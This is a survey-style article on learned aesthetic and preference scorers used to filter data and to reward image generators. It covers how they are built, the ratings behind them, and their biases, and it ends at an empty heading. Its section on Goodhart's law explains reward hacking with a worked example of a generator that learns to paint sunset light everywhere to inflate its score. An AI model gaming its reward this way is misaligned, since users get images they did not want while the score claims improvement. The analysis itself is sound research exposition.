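# Aesthetic and preference scorers as reward signals for image generation

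## Image generators, scorers and the places where a score is used

An aesthetic or preference scorer is a learned model that takes an image and returns a number meant to represent how much people would like it. Developers of text-to-image generators, the programs that turn a written prompt into a picture, use these scores at almost every stage, from selecting training data to comparing finished models. An aesthetic scorer, such as the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor of 2022, receives only the image and predicts the rating people would give it. A preference scorer receives both the image and its prompt, and is trained on people's choices between images. When a developer trains a generator to raise a scorer's output, that output is called the reward. Two recurring questions are what the score measures and what happens to pictures when raising it becomes the goal.

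### How a generator makes a picture

Most image generators today are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. To train a flow model, developers take a picture x from the training set, draw a field of random noise ε of the same size, and blend the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)ε + t·x

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean picture. The difference x − ε, known as the velocity, is the straight route from the noise to the picture. A neural network receives the blend, the value of t and the prompt c, and outputs an estimate of that velocity, v(xₜ, t, c). Training lowers the squared error

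‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (x − ε)‖²

averaged over many pictures, noise fields and values of t. Many different pictures could lie behind one noisy blend, and the best possible estimate, as *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) notes, is the average of all the velocities that fit it.

To make a new picture, the generator starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves a short way along the estimated velocity. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the velocity at each step as pointing toward the average of all clean images consistent with the current noisy one. Early on, that average is a blur because almost any picture is still possible. Each step narrows the possibilities, and detail appears. Many diffusion models predict the noise ε instead of the velocity, but this makes little difference in principle because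 either can be calculated from the other, given the blend and t.

Real systems add other parts to this core. The generator *Lens* (2026), for example, has a compressor that turns images into a compact code, a network that removes noise from the code, a language model that converts the prompt into numbers, and a component that rewrites vague prompts as detailed ones.

Run exactly as described, a diffusion model often gives poor pictures that match the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, a sampling method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, developers blank out the prompt for a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without one. At each sampling step the network makes both predictions, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

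guided prediction = D(no prompt) + w · [D(prompt) − D(no prompt)]

Here D is the network's current estimate of the clean picture. With w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted estimate. A larger w moves the estimate further in the direction the prompt changes it, so the picture fits the prompt better, but pictures vary less from one to the next and, at high settings, have harsh colour.

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, explain the harsh colour by splitting the push into two parts. One part is parallel to the predicted image, so adding it scales the image up and moves every value toward the end of its range. If this part is a twentieth of the size of the image and w is 5, the step multiplies the image by 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2, and later steps can do the same. The other part, at right angles to the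 image, produces most of the improvement in quality. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, attribute the harsh colour to redundant information that accumulates in the low frequencies, which are roughly the broad areas of tone rather than the fine detail. On either account, a guidance setting alone can cause garish colour, so anyone attributing it to a scorer has to rule out guidance first.

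### Why human judgments stand in for a test of beauty

The squared error above does not measure whether people like an image. It weights a dull snapshot and an admired photograph equally, so a generator reaches a low error by reproducing the mix of images it was trained on, including the dull ones. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, list some qualities the objective does not directly capture: harmony of composition, texture, faithfulness to the prompt and coherence of style.

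In mathematics or programming, a developer can often close such a gap by automatically checking whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that rewards for pictures are mostly imperfect stand-ins for human preference that can't be verified this way. An object detector can check part of whether a picture matches its prompt, such as whether it contains a boat, but not whether the picture is any good.

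Many philosophers of art think no one can write the missing check down as a rule. Kant denied that there are any principles of beauty. In 1949, Arnold Isenberg imagined a critic who praises a painting for the wavelike contour that the figures in its foreground form. Nobody believes that every painting with such a contour is better for it, so the critic cannot be applying a rule to that effect. On Isenberg's view, the critic is directing other people's eyes to something they can then see for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) discusses this view alongside later attempts to defend principles, including John Bender's proposal that critics argue from claims that works with a certain property tend to be better for it.

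Learned scorers fit Bender's picture rather well. Even philosophers who reject laws of taste generally accept that beauty depends on a thing's other features, so that two objects cannot differ in beauty without differing in some other way. A statistical model might therefore learn regularities too complex for anyone to state. But a principle drawn from observed cases can be no sounder than the observations, a difficulty the encyclopedia raises for tendencies and one that applies fully to scorers. A scorer's observations are the judgments of the people who labelled its training images.

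### How a scorer turns a picture into a number

Labelled images are scarce compared with unlabelled ones, so most scorers start from a network that has already learned about images in some other way. A common starting point is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other half turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training used batches of 32,768 image–text pairs and adjusted both halves so that the embeddings of true pairs pointed in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs from the same batch did not. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

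A CLIP embedding summarizes an image in terms useful for finding its caption. CLIP's training does not reward judging quality, but captions contain words like "stunning", so the embedding may include some information about quality. To build a scorer, developers either add a small network that maps the embedding to a rating or retrain CLIP on human preferences.

The other common starting point is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that accepts images as well as text. Its developers can have it rate a picture from 1 to 5 and read off the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Xu and colleagues take the average that those probabilities imply:

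score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

If a model puts probability 0.1 on a rating of 3, 0.6 on 4 and 0.3 on 5, its score is the weighted average, 4.2. Averaging matters for training because the score can reflect improvements too small to change the most likely rating.

### Five uses of one score

Developers use scores to choose training data, pick the best of several outputs, steer sampling, fine-tune the generator and rank models. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes all five uses. We can compare them by imagining a picture of a rowing boat on a lake under a flat grey sky, and a scorer that rates pictures from 1 to 10.

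Aesthetic scores are first used to filter training data. Suppose a large collection of web images includes a photograph of a boat on a grey lake, and a developer who wants attractive images keeps only those that score above 5. The photograph scores 4.8, so the developer discards it along with many other overcast scenes. The next generator is then trained on fewer grey lakes than the web contains, and its users won't know that the photograph was removed.

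A scorer can be used after the generator has been trained. In a procedure called best-of-n, the service generates several images from the same prompt (eight, for example), each starting from different noise, and shows only the one with the highest score. This does not change the generator, so the scorer can only choose among images the generator was already likely to make.

Steering goes further. The noise at the start largely decides which boat comes out at the end, so a program can calculate how a slight change in the noise would change the score, make that change, and repeat. One such method uses the update

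ε ← ε + η∇[K(ε) + λR(G(ε, p), p)]

where G is the generator, p the prompt, R the scorer and ∇ the direction of steepest increase. The number η sets the size of each step, λ sets the weight of the score, and K is a term that keeps the noise within reasonable bounds. After some dozens of rounds the user may have a boat that no handful of random draws would have produced.

Fine-tuning changes the generator's own weights so that high-scoring pictures become more likely from any noise field. Several algorithms do this. The change persists across requests and affects every user, without the scorer running. A developer who fine-tunes on boats and a few thousand other scenes also changes how the generator draws a fish market or a hospital corridor.

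Last, a research group gives the boat prompt and many others to two generators and reports the average score of each. These scores don't change any picture directly, but they determine which generator looks better in print, and so which methods other people copy. The same scorer may also be used for both training and evaluation. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of an image, describes the practice of using the same reward models to construct the training data and to evaluate the result. A quirk in the scorer then both shapes the generator and raises its score.

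### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). It is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

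Suppose that people who take care over their photographs often go out at dawn or dusk. Raters like the careful photographs, and a scorer trained on their ratings learns a slight preference for warm light along with everything else. Write its output as

score = liking + 0.3 × warmth

with warmth on a scale from 0 to 10. In ordinary photographs warmth runs from about 3 to 5, which shifts the score by 0.6 at most, while liking runs from 2 to 9. The scorer ranks ordinary photographs almost perfectly, and a test on such photographs would reveal nothing wrong.

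A developer then fine-tunes a generator to raise this score. Before training, its grey lake has a liking of 6 and a warmth of 4, for a score of 7.2. The generator learns to add orange light more easily than it learns better composition, and orange light raises the score on every prompt. By the end of training, it gives every scene the light of a sunset, even the hospital corridor. The lake's warmth is now 10, which brings the score up to 8.0, but the liking that the score was meant to track has dropped to 5 among people who asked for a grey sky.

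This is reward hacking, in which the score rises while people find the images worse or not what they wanted. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one, and show that this almost never holds. Across all the behaviours a system might adopt, including random ones, it requires one of the two rewards to be constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition closer to practice, with two conditions. The score must correlate with the true goal on the starting model's outputs, and optimising the score must produce a model that serves the true goal less well than the starting model did. The sunset generator meets both. A generator whose score rose steeply while people liked its images only slightly more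 would meet only the first, so this definition would not count it as reward hacking.

Two things went wrong at the lake. The photographer's care had led to both the warm light and the liking, so adding the light without the care gained nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from text, in which a scorer may learn to reward long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training also pushed the generator to a warmth of 10, far outside the range where the scorer had proved reliable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of failure extremal and describes it as harder to foresee than the mild shortfall that any imperfect correlation produces, because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

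The expected harm depends on the scorer's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest case, in which the measure equals the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough (the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), higher scores go with worse results among the highest-scoring cases. A scorer that is nearly always right but wildly wrong about a few strange images is therefore more dangerous as a target than its average accuracy suggests.

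### Three things a score may measure

The example took for granted that "liking" was the true goal. In practice people read at least three different quantities into a scorer's output.

Technical quality concerns sharpness, noise, exposure and freedom from visible faults such as a hand with six fingers. It is the easiest of the three qualities to check, and some scorers learn it from images that their developers deliberately degraded. Average liking is the mean rating that a group of people would give, so it depends on the group as well as the picture. The average also hides disagreement. If half the raters give a picture 9 and half give it 1, it scores 5, the same as a picture that everyone rates 5. Artistic merit is what a critic attributes to a work by calling it good, and people commonly suppose that a majority can be wrong about it. A picture can easily be strong in one of these qualities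 and weak in the others. For example, a grainy, tilted photograph of the boat may be technically poor and get low ratings from most people, but still have the most artistic merit of the set.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) traces the distinction between liking and merit to Kant. Someone who calls a wine nice reports a pleasure, and others may differ without error, whereas someone who calls a thing beautiful claims that others ought to agree. What most people like does not settle whether that claim is correct. Some experimental philosophers dispute this, citing questionnaires about whether such judgments can be correct. The entry replies that questionnaires are a poor guide to how people judge in practice. If these philosophers are right, average liking may be all there is to measure, and one would still have to decide whose liking to average.

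Arthur Danto's argument from look-alikes raises a further problem for any scorer that uses only pixels. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* look more or less like the cartons that supermarkets received, and Danto held that two works can look identical and still differ in artistic value. An aesthetic scorer has to give identical images the same score, so if Danto is right, no amount of training data would let it fully measure artistic merit. A preference model also uses the prompt, which supplies some context, but a prompt contains little about who made the work, when, and in response to what, which is the context Danto had in mind.

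Developers' labels do not keep technical quality separate from how much people like a picture. The rubric for the aesthetic reward of Xu and colleagues asks annotators about clarity, lighting, colour balance, material texture and the absence of artifacts. Most of these criteria concern technical quality, with some liking mixed in. Xu and colleagues use a separate reward for whether the picture follows its prompt.

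## Scorers trained on ratings of single images

The simplest training label for a scorer is a number that somebody gave to a single image. Researchers call these labels pointwise, while pairwise labels record which of two images somebody preferred. Paying people for hundreds of thousands of ratings is expensive, so early researchers copied ratings from websites where photographers already rated each other's work.

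### AVA and NIMA

The best-known collection of this kind is AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis). Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) built it from about 255,000 photographs on DPChallenge, a site that runs themed photography contests. Each photograph had between 78 and 549 votes, 210 on average. DPChallenge asked its members to vote from 1 (a "bad" photo) to 10 (a "good" photo) and to give the contest's topic the most weight. The votes therefore partly reflected how well a photograph fit a theme such as "Skyscape".

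Average votes also varied by theme. "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" were among the lowest-scoring contests, with average votes of about 4.8, compared with about 5.5 across the dataset. Murray and colleagues took this as a sign that bleak themes lower votes, although those contests may have attracted weaker photographs. Either way, a scorer trained on the raw averages could learn to give gloomy subjects lower scores.

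Among photographs with similar average scores, those that split the voters tended to be unconventional. One entry for a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46, but its votes had a standard deviation of about 2.3, compared with a typical 1.4. The comments suggest that many voters found it funny and others found it rude.

Talebi and Milanfar (2017), in *NIMA*, built a scorer that predicts this spread as well as the average. They took a network that could already recognize objects, replaced its last layer with ten outputs, one for each rating from 1 to 10, and trained it to match the share of voters who gave each rating. If pₖ is the predicted share for rating k, then

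mean: μ = Σ k·pₖ

spread: σ = √[Σ (k − μ)²·pₖ]

Their training penalty, the earth mover's distance, measures how far votes would have to move along the scale to turn the prediction into the truth:

EMD = √[(1/10) Σ (P(k) − Q(k))²]

P(k) and Q(k) are the true and predicted shares of votes at k or below. Suppose every voter rated a photograph 7. If the network predicts that everyone rates it 6, the two shares differ at only one value of k, and the distance is √0.1, or 0.32. If it predicts that everyone rates it 1, the shares differ at six values, and the distance is √0.6, or 0.77. The usual classification loss would penalize both mistakes equally.

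On AVA photographs held back from training, the best version's predicted average ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the real averages, but the correlation for the spread of ratings was only 0.23. Predicting how much people will disagree about a picture is evidently much harder than predicting their average rating.

Talebi and Milanfar also used the score to edit pictures. They generated 726 versions of a photograph with different settings for detail, shadow and brightness, and selected the one with the highest score. Versions with high contrast and boosted detail tended to score higher. They present the results as improvements, though the evidence is a set of example pictures.

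### The LAION predictor step by step

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used a scorer to pick out the attractive images in LAION-5B, its collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. The scorer, described in *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022), predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image" on a scale from 1 to 10.

The program shrinks the image and passes it through a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, which turns it into an embedding of 768 numbers. It then normalizes the embedding, dividing every number by the embedding's overall length so that only its direction matters. Finally, a small network called the head converts the result into a score. In IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, the head has five layers, but the nonlinear steps that would normally sit between them are switched off. Five linear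 layers in a row can do no more than one, so the head's roughly 928,000 stored numbers reduce to a formula with 769:

e = z / ‖z‖

score = w·e + b

Here z is the CLIP embedding, ‖z‖ is its length, w is a list of 768 weights and b is a constant.

Imagine that embeddings had three numbers, with w = (1.5, 3, −2.4) and b = 4.4. Say CLIP gives the photograph of the boat on the grey lake the embedding (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so e = (⅔, ⅓, ⅔), and

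score = 1.5 × ⅔ + 3 × ⅓ − 2.4 × ⅔ + 4.4 = 4.8

If the same lake at sunset has the embedding (2, 2, 1), its length is also 3 and its score is 1 + 2 − 0.8 + 4.4 = 6.6.

The head applies the same weights, w, to every picture, so an embedding scores higher the more closely it points in the direction of w, whatever the subject. The head cannot learn that warm light improves a picture of a lake but spoils one of a hospital corridor unless CLIP's embedding already encodes that combination. LAION used a similar idea in its image search, where an "aesthetic" option adds the average embedding of images in a chosen score range to the embedding of the user's query.

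Schuhmann also tried nonlinear heads, some of which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. He chose the linear head because he liked its rankings of LAION-5B images best.

### Three sets of ratings

Schuhmann trained version 1 of the predictor on about 5,000 ratings from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of AI-generated images (LAION's page for that version says 4,000). Users of a chat bot typed prompts and rated the resulting images. The bot's documentation, JD-P's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, says its purpose is to train models that steer generated images toward human preferences, so the ratings were meant for roughly this use from the start. According to Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, the full collection has more than 238,000 images, made from over 40,000 prompts, and more than 176,000 ratings.

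For version 2, Schuhmann used the larger Simulacra collection and added AVA and a new set called LAION-Logos, which he gathered to help the predictor with images that contain text. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues tracked down all three sets for *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). The image counts in the table come from that paper, and the rating totals are estimates based on its average number of ratings per image.

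| Source | Rated images | Ratings | What raters judged | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | about 176,000 | how much they liked a generated image | 1–10 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | about 40,000 | how professional a logo looked and how much they liked it | 1–10 |
| AVA | 255,530 | about 54 million | how good a photograph was, given the contest's theme | 1–10 |

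In his announcement, Schuhmann mentions only 15,000 logos and one kind of aesthetic rating. But the published data, *aesthetic logo ratings*, contain two scores from each rater, one for professionalism and one for preference. For one image, three raters gave 3, 8 and 2 for professionalism and 4, 4 and 1 for preference. Schuhmann does not say which of the two scores he used in training.

AVA supplies nearly all the votes but only about 60% of the images. Training used one number per image, so an AVA average based on 200 votes and a single person's opinion of a logo each became one label. The typical image in both Simulacra and LAION-Logos has one rating. The labels also mean different things. A 7 in AVA may reflect a clever answer to a contest theme, while a 7 in Simulacra usually means that one person liked the picture. Taylor and colleagues point out that the predictor treats the two as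 the same quantity.

### How many images pass each threshold

Schuhmann used version 2 to score the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B that have English captions, and published a subset of the images scoring above each of several cut-offs. Each subset contains all those with higher cut-offs.

| Minimum score | Images | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
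| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.026% |

Half the images pass a cut-off of 4.5, but only about one in 3,800 passes a cut-off of 6.5. The cut-off used for the first Stable Diffusion generator was 5, and raising it to 6 removes 98% of the images that pass at 5.

The scores are so tightly clustered that small biases matter. Four times as many images pass a cut-off of 6 as pass one of 6.25. If the predictor overrated one kind of picture by 0.25 points, and the scores of those pictures were otherwise distributed like the rest, about four times as many of them would pass the 6.25 cut-off as without the bias.

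A cut-off also means little without the version number. By LAION's counts, version 1 scored about 15% of the English-captioned images above 6, compared with 0.5% for version 2. LAION therefore used higher cut-offs for version 1's published subsets, which had 120 million images above 7 and 8 million above 8. AVA probably explains much of the difference, because its averages of some 200 votes are rarely far from 5.5. Talebi and Milanfar note that models trained on these averages usually predict scores close to that figure. Single ratings, like those used for version 1, cover far more of the scale.

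### What the score leaves out

Like any aesthetic scorer, the predictor scores an image without using the prompt, so an attractive picture of a horse can score highly even if the user asked for a rowing boat.

It also works from a very small copy of the picture. ViT-L/14 accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, while a generated image of 1,024 by 1,024 has about 21 times as many pixels. A hand 90 pixels wide shrinks to about 20, which makes a sixth finger easy to miss. The standard preparation for CLIP shrinks the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps only the middle of the longer one, so a widescreen picture loses 44% of its width before scoring, and a boat carefully placed near the edge of the frame may be cut out.

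Fixed input sizes are a common compromise. Hosu (2019) explains in *Effective Aesthetics Prediction With Multi Level Spatially Pooled Features* that AVA's photographs come in thousands of sizes, but graphics processors work efficiently only on batches of one size. Talebi and Milanfar tried training on full-resolution crops, which preserve detail, but got poor results and blamed the change in composition.

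Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement among raters. The predictor was trained on a score of 5.46 for the "Faceless" photograph, about what a competent snapshot that nobody disliked might receive, and a cut-off of 6 would exclude both.

### Scorers built on vision-language models

Many newer scorers replace the small head with a vision-language model, as Xu and colleagues' rating model does. *ArtiMuse* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is built on InternVL-3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. It scores images from 0 to 100 and can also write a critique under eight headings, such as composition, originality and emotional effect.

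To produce the score, Cao and colleagues matched each whole number from 0 to 100 with a short letter pair already in the model's vocabulary. The score is the average of these numbers, weighted by the model's probabilities for the pairs, as in the 1-to-5 ratings of Xu and colleagues. The finer scale helps only slightly. On AVA, ArtiMuse's rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 when a scorer puts images in exactly the raters' order, was 0.827 with all 101 levels, 0.823 with five levels and 0.820 when the model wrote the number as text. The gain over older networks such as NIMA is much larger. NIMA reached 0.61, although on a different selection of AVA photographs.

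ArtiMuse's probabilities resemble NIMA's spread of votes, but ArtiMuse was trained on one overall score per image, whereas NIMA was trained on the full set of votes for each photograph. The spread of ArtiMuse's probabilities therefore shows the model's uncertainty about that score, which does not necessarily match how much people disagree.

ArtiMuse comes with 10,000 new images, including paintings, calligraphy, product designs and generated pictures as well as photographs. The supplement to *ArtiMuse* reports that more than 30 people, most of them art professionals, annotated the images, with at least four judging each one. They scored each of seven qualities out of ten, and the final score is a weighted sum. Overall impression counts for 38%, originality and theme for 15% each, and composition for only 7%. The annotators' agreement was high (0.82, where 1 is perfect), partly because the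 team had filtered out ratings that deviated by more than 4 points. That filter would also remove the kind of split opinion that the "Faceless" photograph provoked.

ArtiMuse's written critiques are potentially more useful than a score alone, because a reader can check them against the picture. General-purpose models tend to praise everything, and Cao and colleagues collected expert criticism partly to correct this. However, a language model wrote most of the critiques used in training. For about 352,000 images from older datasets, including AVA, the team gave a model the existing score, told it that an expert panel had awarded it, and asked for an analysis. Cao and colleagues list the raters in those datasets as non-experts. A critique from ArtiMuse can therefore sound like a professional's reasoning even where it imitates a model's invented justification for non-experts' ratings.

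A larger model's scores still depend on whose ratings it learned from. When Cao and colleagues trained ArtiMuse's scoring on AVA alone and tested it on their own collection, the rank correlation was 0.40. Training on that collection's ratings raised it to 0.61.

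## Preference models trained on comparisons between images

When people rate images on a numeric scale, one person's 7 may be another person's 5, and raters in different projects may not even be judging the same quality. Asking people which of two images is better avoids the need for a scale, but it doesn't ensure that they judge the same quality. The best-known preference models were trained on choices from groups of people who had quite different instructions, and some were asked only to pick what they liked.

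### From choices to scores

A comparison records a winner, but a scorer has to give every image a number. Most preference models connect the two with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each image a positive strength and makes an image's chance of winning equal to its share of the pair's combined strength. If images A and B have scores a and b, and their strengths are eᵃ and eᵇ, then

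P(A chosen) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose a is 2.0 and b is 1.0. Then e^(−1) is 0.37, and the chance that someone chooses A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference counts.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become more probable. The penalty for each comparison is

loss = −log P(winner) = log(1 + e^(loser's score − winner's score))

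If image A scores 2.0 and image B scores 1.0, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when the person chooses B. Training raises the chosen image's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the image that wasn't chosen, which is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if the person chose B. If 73 of 100 people choose A, these changes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1.0. If 95 choose A, the gap grows to log(95/5), about 2.9.

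The gap therefore reflects how many people prefer A, not how strongly they prefer it. If all 100 slightly prefer A, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap grows. The formula also doesn't connect the scores for different prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every boat picture and nothing to the hospital corridors changes no prediction, because people only compare boats with boats. A single score per image can't represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

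### Users choosing for themselves

The first version of the Human Preference Score (HPS), from 2023, is a CLIP model retrained on about 25,000 choices collected from the Discord chat server of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. In each choice, a user had picked one of four images.

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a public web app to collect people's preferences between images. A visitor types a prompt, sees two images, and picks the preferred one or declares a tie, with no rubric to follow. The app keeps replacing the rejected image with a new one until the visitor changes the prompt. The team recruited visitors through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and banned people who judged unreasonably fast. The version of the data used for training has 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal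 2.0 and versions of the larger Stable Diffusion XL, at various classifier-free guidance settings.

The resulting model, PickScore, is a retrained version of CLIP. Its score is the match between the prompt's embedding and the image's embedding, multiplied by a constant:

score = T · (text embedding · image embedding)

Kirstain and colleagues treat a tie as a vote split evenly between the two images. If the tied images have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.12, and training pulls the scores closer together. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) show in *HPSv3* that when there is a clear winner, this loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. Kirstain and colleagues trained their model in less than an hour on eight GPUs.

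Users of the app usually preferred images made at a guidance setting of 9 to those made at 3. Kirstain and colleagues observe that higher settings tend to produce more vivid images, which people typically like. They also noticed that PickScore often ranked the prettier image higher than plain CLIP did, sometimes even when that image matched the prompt less well. Both findings are unsurprising for people using an image generator for fun. PickScore learned the taste of such people in 2023, from their choices among that year's images.

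### Annotators working to a rubric

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) regarded users' clicks as noisy and without consistent standards, so for *ImageReward* they hired annotators through a professional company. Kirstain's team took the opposite view, that paid workers lack the motivation of someone who wants a picture and can't know what the writer of a prompt had in mind. Both objections seem right. Users know what they want but differ from one another, and annotators are more uniform because they follow instructions about what to prefer.

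The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts written by users, along with the images made from them. Xu, Liu and colleagues selected 10,000 varied prompts, each with four to nine images. Annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, alignment (whether the picture matches the text) and fidelity (whether things look as they should), and ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies. Then they ranked all the images for the prompt, and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs. After two months the team had 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

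The rubric defines the best image as the one that is most aligned, faithful and harmless, and it usually puts fidelity and harmlessness ahead of alignment. Its examples of low fidelity include a unicorn with several horns and a person eating noodles by hand. The highest fidelity rating requires a picture to be "beautiful and coordinated" as well as free of errors. One rule on harm is "Images that cause psychological discomfort when seen are harmful." Annotators who follow it will tend to mark down a frightening picture even when the user asked for a horror scene. For hard cases, the rubric gives annotators a question about taste: "Which generated images would you prefer to receive from AI painters?"

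The annotators worked from machine translations of the prompts into Chinese. Many were expected not to recognize the Western artists and styles that users mentioned, so the guide advised them to look these up unless not knowing them made no difference to the marks. One person annotated each prompt, and an inspector checked the work. On average across prompt categories, annotators found body problems in 21% of images, so a good part of what ImageReward learned must concern the malformed limbs in early Stable Diffusion images.

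ImageReward is built on BLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions. Unlike CLIP, BLIP lets the text and image features interact before a small network produces the score. It overfitted so quickly that Xu, Liu and colleagues froze 70% of its layers. They then used ImageReward to fine-tune a generator with a method called ReFL, which the next section covers along with other training methods.

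### Larger collections

HPS v2, also from 2023, has about 798,000 choices between images. Its 103,700 prompts are photo captions and ChatGPT-rewritten prompts from DiffusionDB, and its images are ordinary photographs and outputs from several families of generator. Ma and colleagues, who built HPS v3, put the average agreement among v2's ten annotators per comparison at only 59.9%.

Another way to avoid mixing criteria is to ask about each one separately. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), a model trained on 918,315 choices about aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, detail and overall preference. One network produces all four scores. For each score, a mask hides the prompt words irrelevant to that quality, and the network combines the image with the remaining words.

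HPS v3 extends the second version with newer generators, 57,759 photographs meant to represent the upper end of quality, and choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made for themselves. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic scorer to select the top tenth of photographs in each category, so an earlier scorer helped set the standard of quality for HPS v3. Between 9 and 19 people compared each pair that the team annotated itself. Their instructions were to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, "choose the one you prefer", and not consider only how well the picture fits the text, which leans toward judging appearance. ImageReward's annotators had a set order of priorities and a rule about discomfort.

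For training, the team kept only annotated pairs with a confidence above 95% (in one example, eight votes out of nine gave 98%). Like ArtiMuse's filter on ratings, this removes most of the images people disagree about. The final training set of about 1.5 million pairs also includes 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward and 150,000 from Midjourney. HPS v3 thus treats strangers' personal preferences, judgments based on a rubric and assessments of artistry as evidence about a single quantity, much as the LAION predictor did with its three sets of ratings.

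| Model | Prompts and images | Who chose | How they chose | Comparisons | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v1 | Stability AI's Discord server | its users | one of four images | about 25,000 | CLIP |
| ImageReward | DiffusionDB | staff of an annotation company | ranking by alignment, fidelity and harmlessness | 136,892 | BLIP |
| PickScore | users' own prompts, several diffusion models | visitors to a web app | personal preference, ties allowed | 583,747 | CLIP |
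| HPS v2 | rewritten captions and user prompts, many generators, some photographs | annotators | one of two images | 798,000 | CLIP |
| MPS | user-written and machine-written prompts, several kinds of generator | annotators | separate choices on four qualities | 918,315 | CLIP |
| HPS v3 | HPS v2's data, newer generators, photographs, Midjourney | screened annotators, Midjourney users | preference, weighing detail, artistry and aesthetics | 1.17 million | Qwen2-VL, a VLM |

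Two other projects collect more detailed feedback than a choice between images. For the dataset RichHF-18K, annotators marked the places in about 18,000 generated images that looked wrong or didn't fit the prompt, along with the words in the prompt that the images failed to depict. VisionReward, a scorer from 2024 built on a vision-language model, answers a list of yes-or-no questions about an image and adds up the weighted answers, so a developer can trace a low score to particular faults.

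### Who the experts are

Papers on preference models use the word "expert" loosely. Xu, Liu and colleagues describe their data as expert comparisons, but their experts are company annotators who were hired after studying the annotation guide and passing a test of agreement with the researchers. Of these annotators, 95.8% have at least college-level education. *Pick-a-Pic* measures PickScore against human experts who were the authors' friends and colleagues.

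Artists had a small role in making HPS v3. Twenty professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and people applying to label the data had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone guessing would pass about six times in a thousand, so the test screens out careless applicants. It also selects for agreement with artists on pairs where artists mostly agree. The annotators who passed included students, freelancers, teachers and engineers as well as artists, and nearly 89% were between 18 and 40. In two examples from Ma and colleagues, annotators averaged about 10 and 6 seconds per pair. These are reasonable ways to learn what attentive members of the public like at a glance. Whether the results agree with panels of professionals is a separate question, which later evidence addresses directly.

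### Accuracy on choices held back from training

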